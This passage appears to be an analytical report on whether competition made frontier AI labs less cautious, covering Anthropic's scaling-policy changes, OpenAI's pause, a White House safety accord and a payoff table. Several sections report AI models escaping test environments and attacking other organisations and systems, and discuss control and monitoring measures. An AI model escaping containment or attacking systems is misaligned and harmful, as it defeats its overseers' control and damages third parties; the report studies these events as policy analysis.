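The appendix contains no promise to delay in a close race against careless rivals, the most dangerous situation in the race models. A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, a threshold that Anthropic said in November it might soon meet. But OpenAI was so close behind that Anthropic would have struggled to find clear evidence that no rival would soon follow, so the promise in the first row would probably not have applied. Anthropic's promises are also weaker than their wording suggests because the company can rewrite them every month. It issued three more versions of the policy between April and late May, according to its list of versions.

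The change had other causes besides competition. Anthropic (2026) says that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also says that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest protections, citing a RAND report that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because the admission would trigger expensive protections or a pause.

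Profit could also explain the change, since a promise to stop training would worry potential investors. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* links the change to threats from the US Defense Department. Anthropic's account doesn't mention those threats, and the timing alone is weak evidence that they mattered. The Wall Street Journal blamed competitive pressure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers that explanation oversimplified but not wrong.

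Judging by Kaplan's remarks and the policy's text, competition was most likely the main reason. But the view in both is that a careful lab must stay in front to do any good, not that Anthropic would go out of business if it stopped.

### What OpenAI held back

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its work on frontier models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. 凤凰网 reports that by the end of September, OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced model and announced that it would not release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

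OpenAI cancelled one version of a model and postponed its share sale, although it had less revenue than Anthropic at the time and depended on outside money. If falling behind makes companies reckless, it should have hurried instead. But it had just suffered a very public failure, and a second escape might have hurt it more than a delay. Cancelling one version of a model also does little harm if the next follows soon. Postponing the share sale didn't cut OpenAI off from funds, since it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

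Other delays are weaker evidence of how cautious the companies are because the government was involved. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The government also prompted the limited first release of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June. A company that complies with an order or a firm request may be no more cautious than one that received neither.

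### Asking for a rule

People at the leading labs competed hard but also asked others to slow them down. In February, Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. In June, when Anthropic offered to support a pause if other labs joined, its co-founder Jack Clark told interviewers that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake.

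In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to keep going "at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving because he thought neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade.

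A lab that refuses to slow down alone but asks for a rule that binds everyone probably fears both the technology and its rivals. Suppose slowing down costs a lab 2 in delayed sales. If a rule makes its rival slow down too, a lab that worries about the danger values the added safety at 5, for a net gain of 3. If it slows down alone, it values the added safety at only 3 and, if its rival is strong, also loses customers worth 10, for a net loss of 9.

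| What the lab worries about | Slowing down alone | Slowing down under a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Danger and rivals | 3 − 2 − 10 = −9 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Danger only | 3 − 2 = 1 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Rivals only | −2 − 10 = −12 | −2 |
| Neither | −2 | −2 |

Only a lab that worries about both danger and falling behind its rivals needs a rule that slows every lab before it will slow down itself. A lab that worried only about danger would slow down without the rule. A lab unconcerned about danger would oppose the rule, because it would delay the lab's sales without benefiting it.

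The exception is a rule that hurts competitors more than the lab itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of using safety to get rules that would slow its rivals, which the company denies. She also notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares days before it called for a pause, so some observers suspected that it wanted publicity. According to Memorandum, two investment firms finalised a $35 billion debt package for Anthropic's chips the following week. The purchase is consistent with either a sincere call for a pause or a bid for publicity, because a company that wanted every lab to slow down but didn't expect that to happen soon would still buy the chips.

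A company also risks little by asking for restraint when the government has ruled it out. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America couldn't pause because "the Chinese won't pause". A company's position on a specific law is therefore more informative than its support for a slowdown in principle. Alex Bores, a member of the New York state legislature, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. The audits would have applied to its competitors too, so a lab that wanted common rules would have had some reason to welcome them. But OpenAI may have thought the proposals were badly designed, and Pachocki may disagree with its lobbyists.

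Williams and Freund similarly argue that if Anthropic thinks it can't act safely alone, it should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

### The White House Accord

What the labs got in September was a voluntary agreement. On the 29th, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.) It followed a run of incidents in which models from several labs had got out of their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company should set up:

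1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use, and that keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

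The accord creates no legal duties, though it says that turning these measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Basu sums up its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed to deadlines, the first of which is 31 December. By then, each must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

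Gan expects the race to go on as fast as before because the accord doesn't limit speed. It sets no waiting period between models and no cap on the computing power a lab may use, so a company could satisfy its auditor and start training a more powerful model the next day.

Audits could still reduce fear if they showed each lab that its rivals were being careful. In its February policy, for instance, Anthropic promised to delay if there was strong evidence that all its main rivals had contained the risk, and good audits might provide that evidence. But under the accord the auditors report to each company's own board, so rivals will learn little unless companies also share the results. Only American companies signed, so audits would not reassure anyone who races mainly out of fear of a Chinese lab.

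### Leaders and laggards

The table compares the clearest decisions with each company's position at the time. One case is from May 2025, when Anthropic was still much smaller than OpenAI. As a precaution, Anthropic introduced stricter protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, but that same month it decided its security measures did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

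| Date | Company | Position | Decision | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Ahead | Reserved the right to lower safeguards | Less |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Behind | Added weapons protections, but exempted insider theft | Mostly more |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Gaining | Dropped its promise to pause, but kept existing protections | Less in future |
| First half of 2026 | OpenAI | Losing ground | Didn't improve monitoring after staff warnings | Less |
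| September 2026 | OpenAI | Behind in revenue | Stopped training one model and cancelled another's release | More |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Ahead | Delayed training by at least six weeks | More |

Across six decisions by two companies, the company became more cautious in two of the three cases where it was behind, and less cautious in two of the three where it was ahead or gaining. Fear of losing should lead to the opposite pattern, but six decisions are far too few to establish any pattern. Which company was ahead is also debatable, since a company can trail in revenue while leading in ability.

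OpenAI's caution seems to have depended more on incidents than on its competitive position. The company became more careful in September after its models attacked other organisations, though its position had hardly changed since the spring.

There is little evidence about companies that were further behind. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, when it was trying to catch up with OpenAI, and published its safety information about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and took more than a month to publish a safety report. Both delays fit the idea that companies take less care over safety when they are behind. But a late report doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests, and xAI was a young company that may have lacked the staff or the interest to publish sooner.

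Counting accidents doesn't settle the question either. 杨 reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed cases in which their models got out of tests and attacked other systems, and that OpenAI has had the most incidents of worrying behaviour. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, blames weak security and careless training at OpenAI but thinks other companies aren't much better. A company that tests more, or reports more honestly, will disclose more incidents, so a lab that has disclosed none may only have looked less carefully.
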